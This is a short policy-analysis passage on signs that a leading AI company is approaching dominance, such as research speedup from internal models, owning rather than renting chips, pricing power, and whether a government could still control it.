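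Companies could also measure directly whether AI is speeding up their research. They could give similar projects to teams with and without their newest internal model, then compare how long the teams took to get results that other researchers accepted. A leading company whose speed advantage grew with each model would be much more worrying than one whose AI only wrote more of its code.

Anthropic would be closer to dominance if it owned most of the world's AI chips than if it rented the same number from Google, because Google could switch the rented chips off. It would also be a warning sign if the leader raised its prices or withheld its best model from paying customers, and they stayed because nobody else could do the work.

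None of these measurements would show whether a government could still control the leading company. A government that relied on the company's AI for its defence might not want to test whether it could.
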